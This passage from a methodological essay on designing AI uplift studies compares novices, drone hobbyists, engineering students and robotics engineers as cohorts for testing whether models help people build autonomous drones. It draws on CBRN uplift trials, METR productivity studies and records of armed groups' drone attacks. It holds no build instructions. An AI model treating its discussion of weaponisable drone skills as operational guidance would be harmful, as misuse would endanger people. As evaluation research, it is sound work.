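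These shares count only drones that somebody finished and sent in. The Kyiv Independent reports that about 12,000 people had registered for People's FPV by early 2024. At roughly the same time, with the fourth intake in training, participants had delivered just over 200 drones, according to Espreso's *How Ukrainian volunteers assemble FPV drones at home*. That is fewer than two drones for every 100 people registered. It isn't a completion rate, because many had only just signed up and parts from China were slow to arrive, but it shows why the 80% isn't a beginner's chance of success. A third of the participants were also soldiers, some of whom would have worked on drones already, and everyone could ask specialists for help, so a person working alone with a video would probably do worse.

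Even so, a person can stop being a novice in a weekend. The biology trial gave each participant up to 156 hours in the laboratory. In a drone study of that length, many novices in the control arm could become competent assemblers. Researchers should therefore define cohorts by what people had done before they enrolled, and exclude from the novice cohort anyone who has attended an assembly workshop.

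That rule will exclude more people over time. Victory Drones, the project behind People's FPV, has trained more than 208,000 people since July 2022, including over 40,000 in 2025, according to Dignitas Fund's *Technology Training*. That figure covers all of the project's courses, so most of those people may never have assembled a drone. Euronews (2025) reports that Lithuania plans to teach more than 22,000 people, including 7,000 children, skills such as flying and building drones by 2028.

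The label "hobbyist" can also be misleading. SocialDrone's volunteers mail their drones to testers, who fly them, so a volunteer could assemble dozens of working drones without ever flying one. That person would be as skilled as a hobbyist at assembly but a novice at everything else.

### Recruiting through clubs, leagues and forums

FPV builders are easier to find than one would expect from their numbers, because they gather in clubs, racing leagues and online forums. The United States had 2,655 officially recognised flying areas at the end of 2025, many of them run by clubs. A study team could ask organisers to pass on an invitation, visit race days, or post on the forums where people ask for help with broken builds. Shops that sell motors and frames may be the most precise way to reach builders, since people who only fly ready-made drones have little reason to buy either.

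Each recruitment channel favours a different kind of hobbyist. In the FAA survey, the 26% of active recreational flyers who made at least half their flights at designated sites owned 12.8 aircraft on average, compared with 2.9 for everyone else, and flew three times as often. Flying sites also attract people with fixed-wing model aeroplanes, who may never have built an FPV drone. Racing leagues select for piloting skill, while forums select for people who are good at finding answers online, which would raise the control arm's success rate and leave less room for the model to improve on it.

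Enthusiasts will volunteer first, however researchers recruit. Only 23% of the recreational flyers the FAA invited responded, and it asked them only to fill in a survey. A study that takes several weekends will attract a smaller and keener group. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the arms fair, but the result will apply to keen hobbyists. Paying participants properly for their time should bring in some less devoted hobbyists, and so should providing a study kit they can use at home. Researchers could also cap the number of places for people who have already built a lot of drones.

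Hobbyist FPV drone builders aren't always who one would expect. The Washington Post interviewed a 27-year-old florist who had built 150 FPV drones in about a year, a 65-year-old energy engineer who had sent off 12, and a 13-year-old boy who had worked on four. Ranking the three by age and occupation would have given the wrong order of experience. In late 2024, SocialDrone's 1,200 volunteers were assembling about 700 drones a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine’s homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military’s needs*. That averages one drone per volunteer every 12 days, or about 30 a year.

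A question such as "Are you an experienced builder?" can't separate the florist from someone who put together one kit last Christmas. For each person, researchers should record:

- how many drones they have built from a kit, how many from parts they chose themselves, and when they finished the latest one
- how much of the work was their own, and whether they had a teacher, a friend or a chatbot to help
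- whether they flew the drone themselves, and what they have repaired after a crash
- which autopilot software they have set up, and whether any of their drones has flown a programmed route
- whether they have written or changed code that ran on an aircraft.

Photographs, parts receipts and flight logs can back up the answers, and short tests can measure piloting and programming skills that a build history leaves out. It is best to group participants by number of builds, in bands such as one, two to five, six to 20 and more than 20. The IT specialist's drop from ten hours to three suggests that builders learn far more from their first few drones than from their fiftieth. Assigning people at random within each band would prevent most of the veterans from ending up in the same arm by chance.

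### When participants share answers

Club members talk to each other about tricky builds. Someone in the AI arm might get a working program from the model and pass it to a clubmate in the control arm, who would then benefit from AI without using it.

Suppose a share $s$ of the control arm gets help this way, and that it does them as much good as having the model would. Then

$$\text{measured uplift} = (1 - s) \times \text{true uplift}.$$

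If the true uplift is 20 points, leaks to a quarter of the control arm would cut the measured uplift to 15. The drop could be larger, because a working program may be more useful than a model that needs persistent prompting to write one.

Sharing inside the AI arm causes the opposite error. If one skilled member writes good software with the model and gives it to four friends in the same arm, the study records five successes with AI, even though only one person succeeded by using it. Participants can also share their work on forums, where everyone in both arms can see it.

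The cleanest remedy is to assign whole clubs to one arm or the other. This keeps most conversations within an arm, but it requires more participants, because people from the same club have similar habits and equipment, so each provides less independent evidence than a stranger would. It also doesn't prevent sharing within the AI arm. Recruiting only one or two people from each club deals with both problems. A study with 100 participants would then need 50 to 100 clubs, which is feasible if people across a large country can take part from home, but not if they all have to come to a workshop in one city.

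Simpler precautions also help. Each participant could get a different course and mat colour, so that a copied program would fail without changes. Participants could agree not to post about the task until the study ends, and researchers could ask everyone afterwards whom they talked to and what they passed on, with no penalty for admitting it. Comparing the submitted programs would catch some copying that people don't admit to.

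### Where the task should start

An obvious objection to hobbyists is that they don't need AI to assemble a drone. If beginners on a volunteer course hand in drones that mostly work, people who have already built ten will nearly all succeed with or without AI. A study of assembly would then show no effect, because the success rate without AI would leave almost no room for improvement.

The objection is right that hobbyists can already assemble a drone, so their task has to start with something they can't already do. Researchers could give every participant the same finished drone, have them show that they can fly it by hand, and only then assign them to a study group. The measured task would begin with setting up the autopilot and end with the drone completing its flight. Identical drones would also remove the large differences in equipment that arise when people use their own tools and parts.

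Finding that starting point takes some care, because free autopilot software can already follow a set route. A good hobbyist might manage that in an evening with a video tutorial, which would bring back the ceiling effect. Placing the mat somewhere the participant doesn't know in advance would make the task harder, because the drone's software would have to recognise it, but that may be too hard for people who can't program. A pilot study with a dozen unaided hobbyists should show whether the task is roughly the right difficulty. Anyone who has already written navigation software for a drone belongs in another cohort.

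A study that gives participants a finished drone measures uplift on only part of the job. In the invented figures, AI raised hobbyists' success with the software by 25 points, but only 80% of them would have built a working drone themselves, so the uplift for the whole build was 20 points. This correction is small for hobbyists but would be large for the general public. Perhaps one in ten of the public could finish the hands-on work, so applying the 25 points to them would overstate the uplift by a factor of ten.

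## The case for engineering students

Many engineering students can program but have never made anything fly, which is the opposite of the problem hobbyists have. The main argument for recruiting them is that they resemble the "novices" in AI companies' safety rules, which often use that word or a similar one for someone who already has a little relevant training.

A large university may also have several thousand engineering students, and a department can email all of them. Their success rates would probably fall between the floor and the ceiling. In the invented results above, 20% of students finished without AI and 45% with it. With 50 students in each arm, we would expect 10 successes in the control arm and 22 or 23 in the AI arm. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, and the success rate in either arm could still rise or fall.

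### What AI companies mean by a novice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, calls for stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for models that help "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". This definition excludes people we would ordinarily call novices, such as a history graduate who has never studied science.

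OpenAI's wording may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Both definitions concern chemical and biological threats, so they apply to drones only by analogy. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and one home-built drone is unlikely to cause anything close to that. Anthropic mentions robotics only as an example of a field in which AI might do the work of top research teams.

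The analogy still seems reasonable, because in any field a model's advice is more dangerous when the user can follow it. But people mostly learn laboratory chemistry at school or university, whereas thousands have learned to assemble drones from online courses and volunteers. A hobbyist who never went to university has a basic relevant technical background for this task. OpenAI's definition is therefore a reason to choose students over complete novices, but not over hobbyists.

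Students don't quite match Anthropic's example either, since they haven't finished their degrees. A final-year student comes close, but a first-year student may know little more than a keen school leaver.

### Entry rules in the Amazon and Nemesys study

Recruiters need a more precise criterion than "basic technical background" to decide whom to accept. For their study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon and Nemesys researchers wanted people with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training". They made this precise by setting an entry maximum for each of four fields, which limited how much relevant training a participant could have. For three of the fields, they also set an entry minimum.

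| Field | Entry minimum | Entry maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished chemistry degree or minor, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished biology degree or minor, or equivalent experience |
| Radiological | One completed college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished physics or related degree that included relevant courses |
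| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

The minimum is low enough that an Advanced Placement class, which American pupils take at secondary school, met it. Many of the "novices" in the 153-person biology trial came from biological fields and would probably have met the minimum for biology, so the two studies may have recruited more similar people than their labels suggest.

A coursework minimum only makes sense if the required courses help with the task. The Amazon and Nemesys researchers did not count anatomy, nutrition or ecology towards the biology minimum. They set no minimum for the nuclear task because ordinary courses teach little that is relevant to it, so people with one course are hardly better prepared than people with none. For a drone, a programming course plausibly helps with the vision code, but a thermodynamics course probably doesn't help with any part of the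 task.

One of the researchers' two reasons for excluding people above the maximum was that skilled people can already do the task without a model, so including them would mix their existing ability with the effect of AI and inflate the measured uplift. The claim about inflation seems wrong for a study with random assignment. If skilled people are equally common in both arms, their ability raises both success rates and cancels out of the difference. Including them would more likely shrink the measured uplift, because they have less room to improve.

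The better reason for a maximum is that safety rules mostly depend on whether a model lets people do things they couldn't do before. This justifies having a maximum but doesn't determine where to set it. Under the chemistry rule, a student could take part the week before graduating but not the week after. The rule would also exclude a chemistry graduate who fits Anthropic's description of the worrying actor.

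Strict rules cost a lot of recruiting effort. The team found its 527 usable participants by inviting more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media, and then checking the 2,000 or more who registered. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

About 29% of those invited registered, and about 26% of those who registered became usable participants. At the same rates, a drone study that wanted 200 students would need about 760 registrations from roughly 2,700 invitations. The real numbers could be higher or lower. Fewer students would fail the check, because far more engineering students have taken a programming course than a course on radiation. But a drone build takes weeks, which would put many students off, whereas the Amazon and Nemesys study asked most people for a single six-hour session and about a third of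 them for another four hours.

Four to six experts graded each written plan without knowing whether its author had used a model, but nobody carried the plans out. Depending on the field, 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted work earned expert-level ratings for the quality of the model's instruction, but only one field showed a material gain over internet search alone. So a model can give good instructions without adding much to what people could find themselves.

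Grading written plans would be a poor way to measure results in a drone study, and it would overstate students' ability in particular. Their courses train them to describe designs on paper, whereas a hobbyist might write a plan with little detail and then build a drone that flies. The entry rules suit a drone study much better than this outcome measure does.

### Entry rules for a drone study

Suppose a drone study required participants to have completed one university-level course in programming or electronics, and excluded anyone who had finished a robotics degree or built an autonomous vehicle. These invented applicants illustrate who would be eligible under that rule.

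| Applicant | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| History student who has never programmed | Out | No relevant course |
| First-year mechanical engineering student with one finished programming course | In | Meets the minimum |
| Final-year electrical engineering student who has never flown a drone | In | Well trained, but below the maximum |
| Web developer with a computer science degree | In | The degree isn't in robotics |
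| Hobbyist who has built 20 FPV drones and taken no courses | Out | No relevant course |
| Second-year student who built a boat that steers itself to a chosen point | Out | Has built an autonomous vehicle |
| Robotics graduate who has worked only with simulations | Out | Has finished a robotics degree |

The rule excludes hobbyists, who are much better prepared to assemble a drone than anyone it admits. Excluding them is acceptable if they have their own cohort, but it is a mistake if the researchers claim to cover everyone with a basic technical background. Researchers making that claim could accept equivalent practical experience in place of a course, as the Amazon and Nemesys researchers did when setting two of their maximums.

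The web developer isn't a student. Researchers who want only students can require current enrolment, but the reason for choosing students was their level of training, and the developer has that too. Including such people would also widen the range of ages.

"Autonomous vehicle" needs a careful definition. Students in many introductory engineering courses build a small wheeled robot that follows a line on the floor, so excluding everyone who has made one could remove much of the student body. A more sensible rule would exclude people who have built something that navigated to a chosen place without a driver.

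The minimum of a programming or electronics course also admits two different kinds of student. Those with only a programming course will probably struggle with the wiring, and those with only an electronics course will probably struggle with the code. If current models help more with code than with hands-on work, the electronics students have more to gain from the AI. Requiring both courses would make the cohort more uniform but smaller. Researchers can instead keep the larger pool by recording which course each person has taken and assigning people to arms separately within each group, so that neither kind of student is concentrated in one arm.

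### Seven student teams and a jet engine

In spring 2026, MIT ran the JARVIS challenge, a contest that tested whether students could build difficult hardware quickly with AI (MIT, *Can AI build a jet engine?*, 2026). Thirty-one undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, make and test a small jet engine. They came from nearly every department in the engineering school, and many had never seen the inside of such an engine. Some teams were all first-year students, while others were mostly final-year students.

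One team withdrew by the end of the first week. Three reached the final, and two completed full engine tests. One, Fast and Fractured, had to stop when its engine's rotor seized against the housing. The other, 811 Crew, won with an engine that started, switched to jet fuel and produced net thrust. These two teams were the more senior ones, and one of the professors in charge said performance correlated strongly with year of study.

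This doesn't measure uplift, because every team had essentially unlimited access to AI and there was no control arm. MIT doesn't explain how students ended up in their teams. If friends chose one another, the teams probably differed in more than seniority. Teammates also succeeded or failed together, so the 31 students provided only seven results.

The contest had too few teams to separate the effect of AI from the effect of training, so it isn't evidence that AI held students back. The winners resisted using AI throughout, and younger students used it more often. But the winning team also included aerospace students who had taken classes on this kind of engine and mechanical engineers who knew how to make parts. Fast and Fractured used AI heavily to compare designs and got to a full test, even though none of its members had worked on such an engine before.

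The finding about year of study is more useful for choosing participants, because it suggests that "engineering students" is too broad a cohort. Suppose half the students in the invented results are in their first year and half in their final year, and split the figures this way:

| Students (invented results) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
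| Final-year | 35% | 75% | 40 points |
| Both together | 20% | 45% | 25 points |

The combined figure doesn't accurately describe either half. A study that recruited from an introductory lecture would find an uplift close to the novices' 6 points, while one that recruited from a final-year project class would find four times as much, even though both had tested engineering students. Researchers should therefore choose the mix of years deliberately and report results for each year, or restrict the study to one or two years.

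The contest also suggests precautions for an uplift study. Professors reviewed the teams' progress every week, and one steered students with questions that hinted at what they had missed. In an uplift study, staff would have to give the same hints to both arms or give none. A teaching assistant noticed that students who got no useful answers from the AI early on became frustrated and stopped using it. A practice session before the study might prevent that. MIT's platform recorded every prompt, which is a better way to measure how much people used AI than asking them afterwards.

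Suppliers mattered a great deal. Companies the students found through AI searches had no interest in their tight schedule, and the ones that delivered already had personal relationships with team members. Drone parts are much easier to buy than jet-engine parts, but a late parcel could still affect who finishes in four weeks. Giving everyone the same box of parts on the first day would remove that source of luck. The study would then not measure any help AI gives with choosing and finding parts, so researchers who care about that should test it separately.

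An older experiment suggests that task difficulty matters as well as the people. *When Faced with Increasing Complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2022) compared how people designed drones with and without AI assistance on a research platform called HyForm. AI helped most when the design goals were moderately complex, and its advantage shrank when they were highly complex. People working alone with AI explored more widely, while those without it put more effort into adjusting design details.

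The paper appeared in February 2022, before ChatGPT, and participants designed drones without having to build them, so the size of the effect is little guide to current models. The pattern is still a reason not to assume that students will automatically score between the floor and the ceiling. A task that is too hard for them would hide a model's benefit, as it would with novices, so a pilot study is needed with students too.

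### Objections to using students

Most undergraduates are in their late teens or early twenties, while people who might misuse a drone could be any age. An older person may have more money, a better workshop and less practice with AI. Age probably affects the result mainly through differences like these, which researchers can measure directly. Some people convicted over drone plots had studied engineering, so engineering students are a plausible stand-in. Researchers could recruit older people with similar training through night classes and alumni lists.

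Recruiting from one campus is a more serious weakness. MIT's students had machine shops, professional design software and expert supervision, and had already passed a very selective admissions process. A result from there might not hold at a local college, and it is hard to guess whether it would overstate or understate the uplift. If 60% of students at a selective university finished without AI, the uplift could be at most 40 percentage points, and a real benefit might look small. At a college where only 5% finished unaided, there would be more room for improvement, but students might be less able to spot the model's mistakes.

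The remedy is to recruit at several universities of different kinds, randomly assign participants to arms within each one, and report results for each university as well as overall. This costs more because every site needs a workshop and somewhere to fly, but it also limits the sharing of answers, which is as likely among classmates as among members of a flying club.

Course credit costs researchers little but is a poor motive for this kind of study. Students working for a grade may do only what earns it. If the grade depends on a working drone, students in the control arm have a strong reason to use a chatbot at home. Students may also find it hard to refuse a teacher who marks their exams. An hourly wage avoids most of these problems. If a university insists on credit, students should earn it by attending, and anyone who would rather not take part should be offered an equivalent assignment.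 Somebody other than their teacher should recruit them.

The hardest objection concerns students who use AI every day. In the AI arm, they may get more out of the model than occasional users would. In the control arm, they lose a tool they rely on and may do worse than people who are used to working without it. Both effects would raise the measured uplift. But those in the control arm may also find it hard to stop using AI, and secret use would lower the measured uplift.

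Long-term AI use also makes the control arm harder to interpret. OpenAI defines its novice threshold by comparison with the tools available in 2021. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2023 has had chatbots throughout, and may have learned to program with one. The student keeps what they learned from the chatbot when it is taken away for a month, so the control arm's success rate measures what students used to AI can do when they temporarily lose it, rather than what people could do in 2021.

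Researchers can reduce these problems without excluding heavy users, who may soon be most students. The Amazon and Nemesys team tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models, and a drone study could do the same. A few practice sessions before the measured task would let control participants get used to manuals and forums again. JARVIS also suggests that students' habits vary more than the stereotype implies, since the winning team was reluctant to use AI even when it was free. A study that recruits enough daily and occasional users can report the uplift for each separately.

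## The case for professional robotics engineers

The people best able to build a dangerous drone may belong to an organised group that can hire an engineer or pay to train one. The group's chances of success then depend on how much AI helps someone who is already skilled, which a study without experts can't measure. Such a study might show that a model turns beginners into passable builders but miss that it also lets a skilled engineer do something no engineer could have done before.

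The earlier calculation of 60 extra successes among 1,000 novices counted every success equally. But a group can copy one engineer's working software onto every drone it owns, so a single expert success may matter more than dozens by isolated novices. How much this matters depends on how often attackers have an engineer.

Because of the ceiling effect, a pass-or-fail task can't show whether AI raises the best that anyone can achieve. Researchers would need a task that people can do more or less well. They could record how many hours the build took, how many flights out of ten ended at the launch point, or how large a field the drone could search for the coloured mat.

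Experts also make the other cohorts' results easier to interpret. If no student finishes in four weeks, the task may be too hard for students, or it may be impossible in that time with the parts supplied. An engineer who finishes in three days shows that the task is possible, much as an experienced researcher did for the hardest stage of Project Fetch, Anthropic's robot-dog experiment. The engineer's time also shows how far the students fell short.

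### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known study of AI and professionals covers only software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a METR trial with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, rather than each developer, to be done with or without access to AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and could use AI on 136 of them. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

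Nearly everyone in such a group finishes nearly every task, so the researchers measured time instead of success:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A negative value means that AI saves time. Almost everybody expected one.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
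| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The measured slowdown had a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they slowed down more on kinds of work they already knew well. The evidence on familiarity is moderate because it comes from comparing small subsets of the tasks. If the same holds for drones, an engineer who has written flight-control code for years might gain little from AI on that code and more on an unfamiliar vision program.

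After weeks of work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, so researchers shouldn't rely on engineers' own estimates of how much a model helped.

### Estimates with newer models

Developers now have much better tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of any speedup, but thinks the true speedup is probably larger than estimated, mainly because some developers declined to work without AI.

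Other estimates are higher and less reliable. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same respondents estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, perhaps because it had led them to do quick tasks of little value. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR technical staff, but only on tasks they did with AI, and describes this as a soft upper bound.

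The most recent figure is for a whole company, Anthropic. METR concluded in a November report, covered in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Anthropic's employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those guesses very little weight.

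AI probably no longer slows most experienced programmers down. But nobody has a reliable number for how much it speeds them up, and none of these estimates involved building hardware.

### Assigning tasks instead of people

METR could learn something from only sixteen developers, far too few for most trials, because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without. The comparison therefore didn't depend on which developers were assigned to which group. This design suits robotics engineers, who are hard to find and differ a lot in speed.

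Suppose $N$ engineers each do $m$ short tasks, and the researchers assign AI task by task. If the researchers assigned whole people to arms instead, and everyone still did $m$ tasks, then matching the precision would take about

$$N \times \left(1 + m\,\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

engineers. Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between engineers' usual times, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance between one engineer's times on different tasks. If the two variances are equal, 16 engineers with 15 tasks each do the work of 256.

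That assumes AI helps every engineer by the same amount. If it doesn't, extra tasks improve the estimate for those 16 engineers but do little to improve it for anyone else. Becker and colleagues had this problem when they looked at experience with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours of it seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. Then a second developer corrected an earlier report and said they had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including that developer reduced the apparent speedup to roughly zero.

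Asking engineers to forecast how long each task will take, before it is assigned to be done with or without AI, also helps. In METR's trial, the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and a plain comparison of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown. Using the forecasts to adjust for difficulty reduced the estimate to 19%. The adjustment also removed some random variation, so the trial could detect smaller effects.

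A long hardware build doesn't suit a design in which each engineer builds one drone with AI and another without it, because what they learn on the first drone carries over to the second. Reversing the order for half of the engineers balances out ordinary practice, but not what they learned from the model. An engineer who learns a fix from the model during the first build can use it in the second, which shrinks the measured effect of AI. Each engineer also supplies only two results after several weeks of work.

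Researchers could instead hand out finished drones and set a dozen short jobs, such as finding a loose connection, making an unsteady drone hover, or writing a program that recognises the mat. The jobs would have to be independent, and the team would need spare aircraft so that a crash in one job doesn't spoil the next. But short jobs leave out getting all the parts to work together, which may be the hardest part of making a drone fly itself. METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours, and the developers in its study noticed that these were smaller than their usual work. A team that wants to study the whole build has to assign people, rather than jobs, to arms, and so needs more participants.

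### Recruiting working engineers

METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 in its second, and it thinks the lower rate discouraged some from taking part. A drone study should base its pay on what robotics engineers charge for contract work in the same country, since a wage that satisfies a student may be a pay cut for an engineer. At $150 an hour, ten engineers working 40 hours each would cost $60,000, not including parts.

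McCaslin and colleagues suggest hourly pay that matches participants' skill, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Becker and colleagues avoided bonuses because developers might have split their tasks into smaller ones or lowered their standards to finish more of them. Milestone bonuses seem safer in a study with a single fixed build, because participants can't split the task and a carelessly built drone will probably fail its flight test.

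Most people approached for a study don't take part, even when it pays well. For METR's first trial, 51 developers expressed interest, the team selected about 20, and 16 took part. In METR's survey, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. If robotics engineers responded at the survey's rate, and those who responded took part at the trial's rate, a team that wanted ten of them would have to email about 1,600. METR's own contacts responded far more often, but people the researchers know may share their training and their views about AI.

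Employers are a further obstacle. The developers in METR's study worked on public code, but a robotics engineer's code usually belongs to a company. An employment contract may forbid outside work or give the employer a claim to anything the engineer invents, and a drone manufacturer may not want to be associated with a study of misuse. The research team should get written consent from employers where contracts require it, settle who owns the study code, tell participants what will be recorded, and provide laptops so that nobody brings in a company's files. Screen recordings were very useful to METR, but they could expose employers' secrets if engineers worked on their own computers.

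### Who counts as a robotics engineer

A software engineer who has never worked on a robot may write better code than most robotics engineers, but has little practice with robots that misbehave even though their code is correct, because a sensor is vibrating or the battery's voltage is dropping under load. The earlier entry rule admitted a web developer alongside students, and that developer would still belong with them after 20 years of building websites.

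Mixing software engineers with robotics engineers could also distort the result. If AI helps people more with unfamiliar work, as METR's trial tentatively suggests, software engineers working on their first robot may gain much more from AI than robotics engineers.

Job titles are a poor guide to who works on robots. Someone called a robotics engineer may only maintain the website where customers order them, while a "field technician" may spend every week reprogramming machines in warehouses. METR instead chose participants by their work. It asked for at least a year of professional experience and six months as an active maintainer of the project, and when it searched for candidates online, it skipped anyone with fewer than five recorded code changes in the previous three months.

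A drone study could accept only people who, within the past three years, have been paid to write or set up software that moved a physical robot and have personally traced faults in that robot. Applicants could describe one such fault and how they found it. An experienced interviewer can judge this account without seeing confidential code. Researchers should note separately whether the robot flew, because an engineer who programs factory arms knows a lot about motors and control but may never have dealt with wind.

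### AI company staff and people with security clearance

An AI company that needs experts quickly may look to its own employees, who have already signed confidentiality agreements and don't need anyone else's consent to take part. A government may prefer people with security clearance for similar reasons. McCaslin and colleagues, whose reporting standard STREAM includes preliminary advice on uplift studies, warn against treating either group as typical. AI company staff may be more technically sophisticated than many threat actors, and people with clearance may know much more about the subject.

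The warning comes from interviews with people who run these studies, not from a measured difference, and it is hard to predict whether the error would raise or lower the measured uplift. The model can help company staff less because of what they already know, but their daily use of AI may raise the measured uplift, as it may with students. They may also help one another, since they know each other and share an office.

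### A reference group of five to ten

The main objection to recruiting engineers is the ceiling effect. They are expensive, and many may finish the task without AI, which leaves little room to measure improvement. A harder task would leave more room, but five engineers in each arm would still be too few. If all five finished with AI and only two without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six.

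A group that small can still be useful for calibrating the task. Before recruiting anyone else, researchers would ask five to ten engineers to do the build without AI. If eight engineers try and all finish, the task is clearly possible in the time allowed, because eight engineers with a true success rate of two-thirds would all finish only about 4% of the time. If none finish, the researchers should change the task or the deadline before spending money on 200 students.

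The engineers' times also give a rough range for how long the task takes. If five engineers are picked at random, there is about a 94% chance that the median time for all such engineers lies between the fastest and slowest of the five times. The median falls outside that range only if all five times are above it or all five are below it. Real volunteers won't be a random sample, so the true chance is lower, but even a rough range is useful for planning. For example, if engineers take between 15 and 40 hours, a weekend is too short for novices.

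AI company staff know more than most attackers, but this matters less when they serve as an expert comparison, provided that none of them helped design the task. McCaslin and colleagues' template for reporting such a comparison asks for the number of experts, their qualifications and years of experience, the time and tools they had, and how they were paid. These details would let readers interpret a result such as students with AI landing drones as accurately as engineers without it. That result wouldn't be an estimate of uplift, because the study wouldn't have assigned people to the two groups at random.

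A reference group also wouldn't show whether AI raises the best that engineers can achieve, which was the main reason for recruiting engineers. Testing that would require a design closer to METR's, with 15 or 20 engineers, many short and difficult tasks, and scores for time and quality as well as success.

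## Who has built drones for attacks

Researchers need records of real attacks and plots to find out how many would-be attackers resemble each cohort. The available records show fairly well which organisations use drones, but they are poor evidence of who built them.

### Attacks by armed groups

A few large organisations carried out most of the recorded drone attacks by non-state groups. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists 1,122 attacks with armed drones by such groups between 2006 and 2023. The Houthis in Yemen carried out 431 of them and Islamic State 257, together 61% of the total. Groups with ties to Iran, including the Houthis, carried out 53.9%.

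A state-backed group can get drones, parts and training from its sponsor. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* describes state-supported groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas as the pioneers, because they had more resources and technical expertise than others. None of the four cohorts is a good proxy for a state-supported workshop.

Groups without a state sponsor also seem to depend on their connections. *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, by Chávez and Swed, compared 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 to see which adopted drones. Links to other groups were the strongest predictor, though Iranian sponsorship also made a difference. Drug-trafficking groups and groups that attacked more intensively were also more likely to start a drone programme. This suggests that groups learn about drones from allies more than they depend on one gifted member,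 but group-level data don't identify who did the work. Swed's project page, *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*, lists a newer dataset by the same researchers under 2026. The dataset's title refers to innovation and adoption by armed groups, so it may not describe individual builders either.

Islamic State's programme fits this pattern. Haugstvedt's count peaked in 2017, almost entirely because of the group's defence of Mosul and Raqqa, and again at a higher level in 2023. The US Air Force's *Miniature Menace* attributes the programme to Islamic State's manpower, funding and foreign connections, and argues that the group lost its ability to acquire drone technology when it lost those connections. Some skilled members presumably survived the group's defeat, so skill alone was probably not enough to keep the programme going.

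*Miniature Menace* also cites Boko Haram, in north-eastern Nigeria, as a group that never developed the network it needed to import drones. This is now out of date for the region. Islamic State West Africa Province, which split from Boko Haram, used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in October 2025, according to Africa Defense Forum's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026).

Drone use has spread quickly elsewhere too. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* reports that ACLED, an organisation that tracks armed conflict, counted 469 armed groups using drones in 2025. ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Colombia's defence ministry recorded 61 and 333 in the same years. Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025) reports that the Jalisco New Generation Cartel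 in Mexico has a dedicated unit of drone operators.

An organisation with full-time drone staff can train its own recruits. Volunteers in Ukraine learned to assemble a drone in hours or days, so a recruit's prior knowledge may matter little after a month. Learning from an experienced teacher is also very different from learning from a chatbot. Uplift studies of people working alone are therefore better evidence about lone plotters than about the groups that carry out most attacks.

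### Ready-made, modified and home-built drones

An attacker who buys a finished drone needs almost none of the skills that a building task measures. Chávez and Swed, in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, distinguish homemade, commercial and military-grade drones, and say that improvements in commercial drones made them available to many more groups from about 2013. Their earlier study, *Off the Shelf* (2020, republished by Eurasia Review), found only three groups with military-grade drones (Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis), but many more when it also counted commercial drones. Africa Defense Forum reports that armed groups in Africa rely on adapted commercial quadcopters.

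Nobody seems to have published the share of attacks that involved home-built drones. Haugstvedt recorded the target, the result and the number of drones in each attack, but not whether the attackers had bought or built them.

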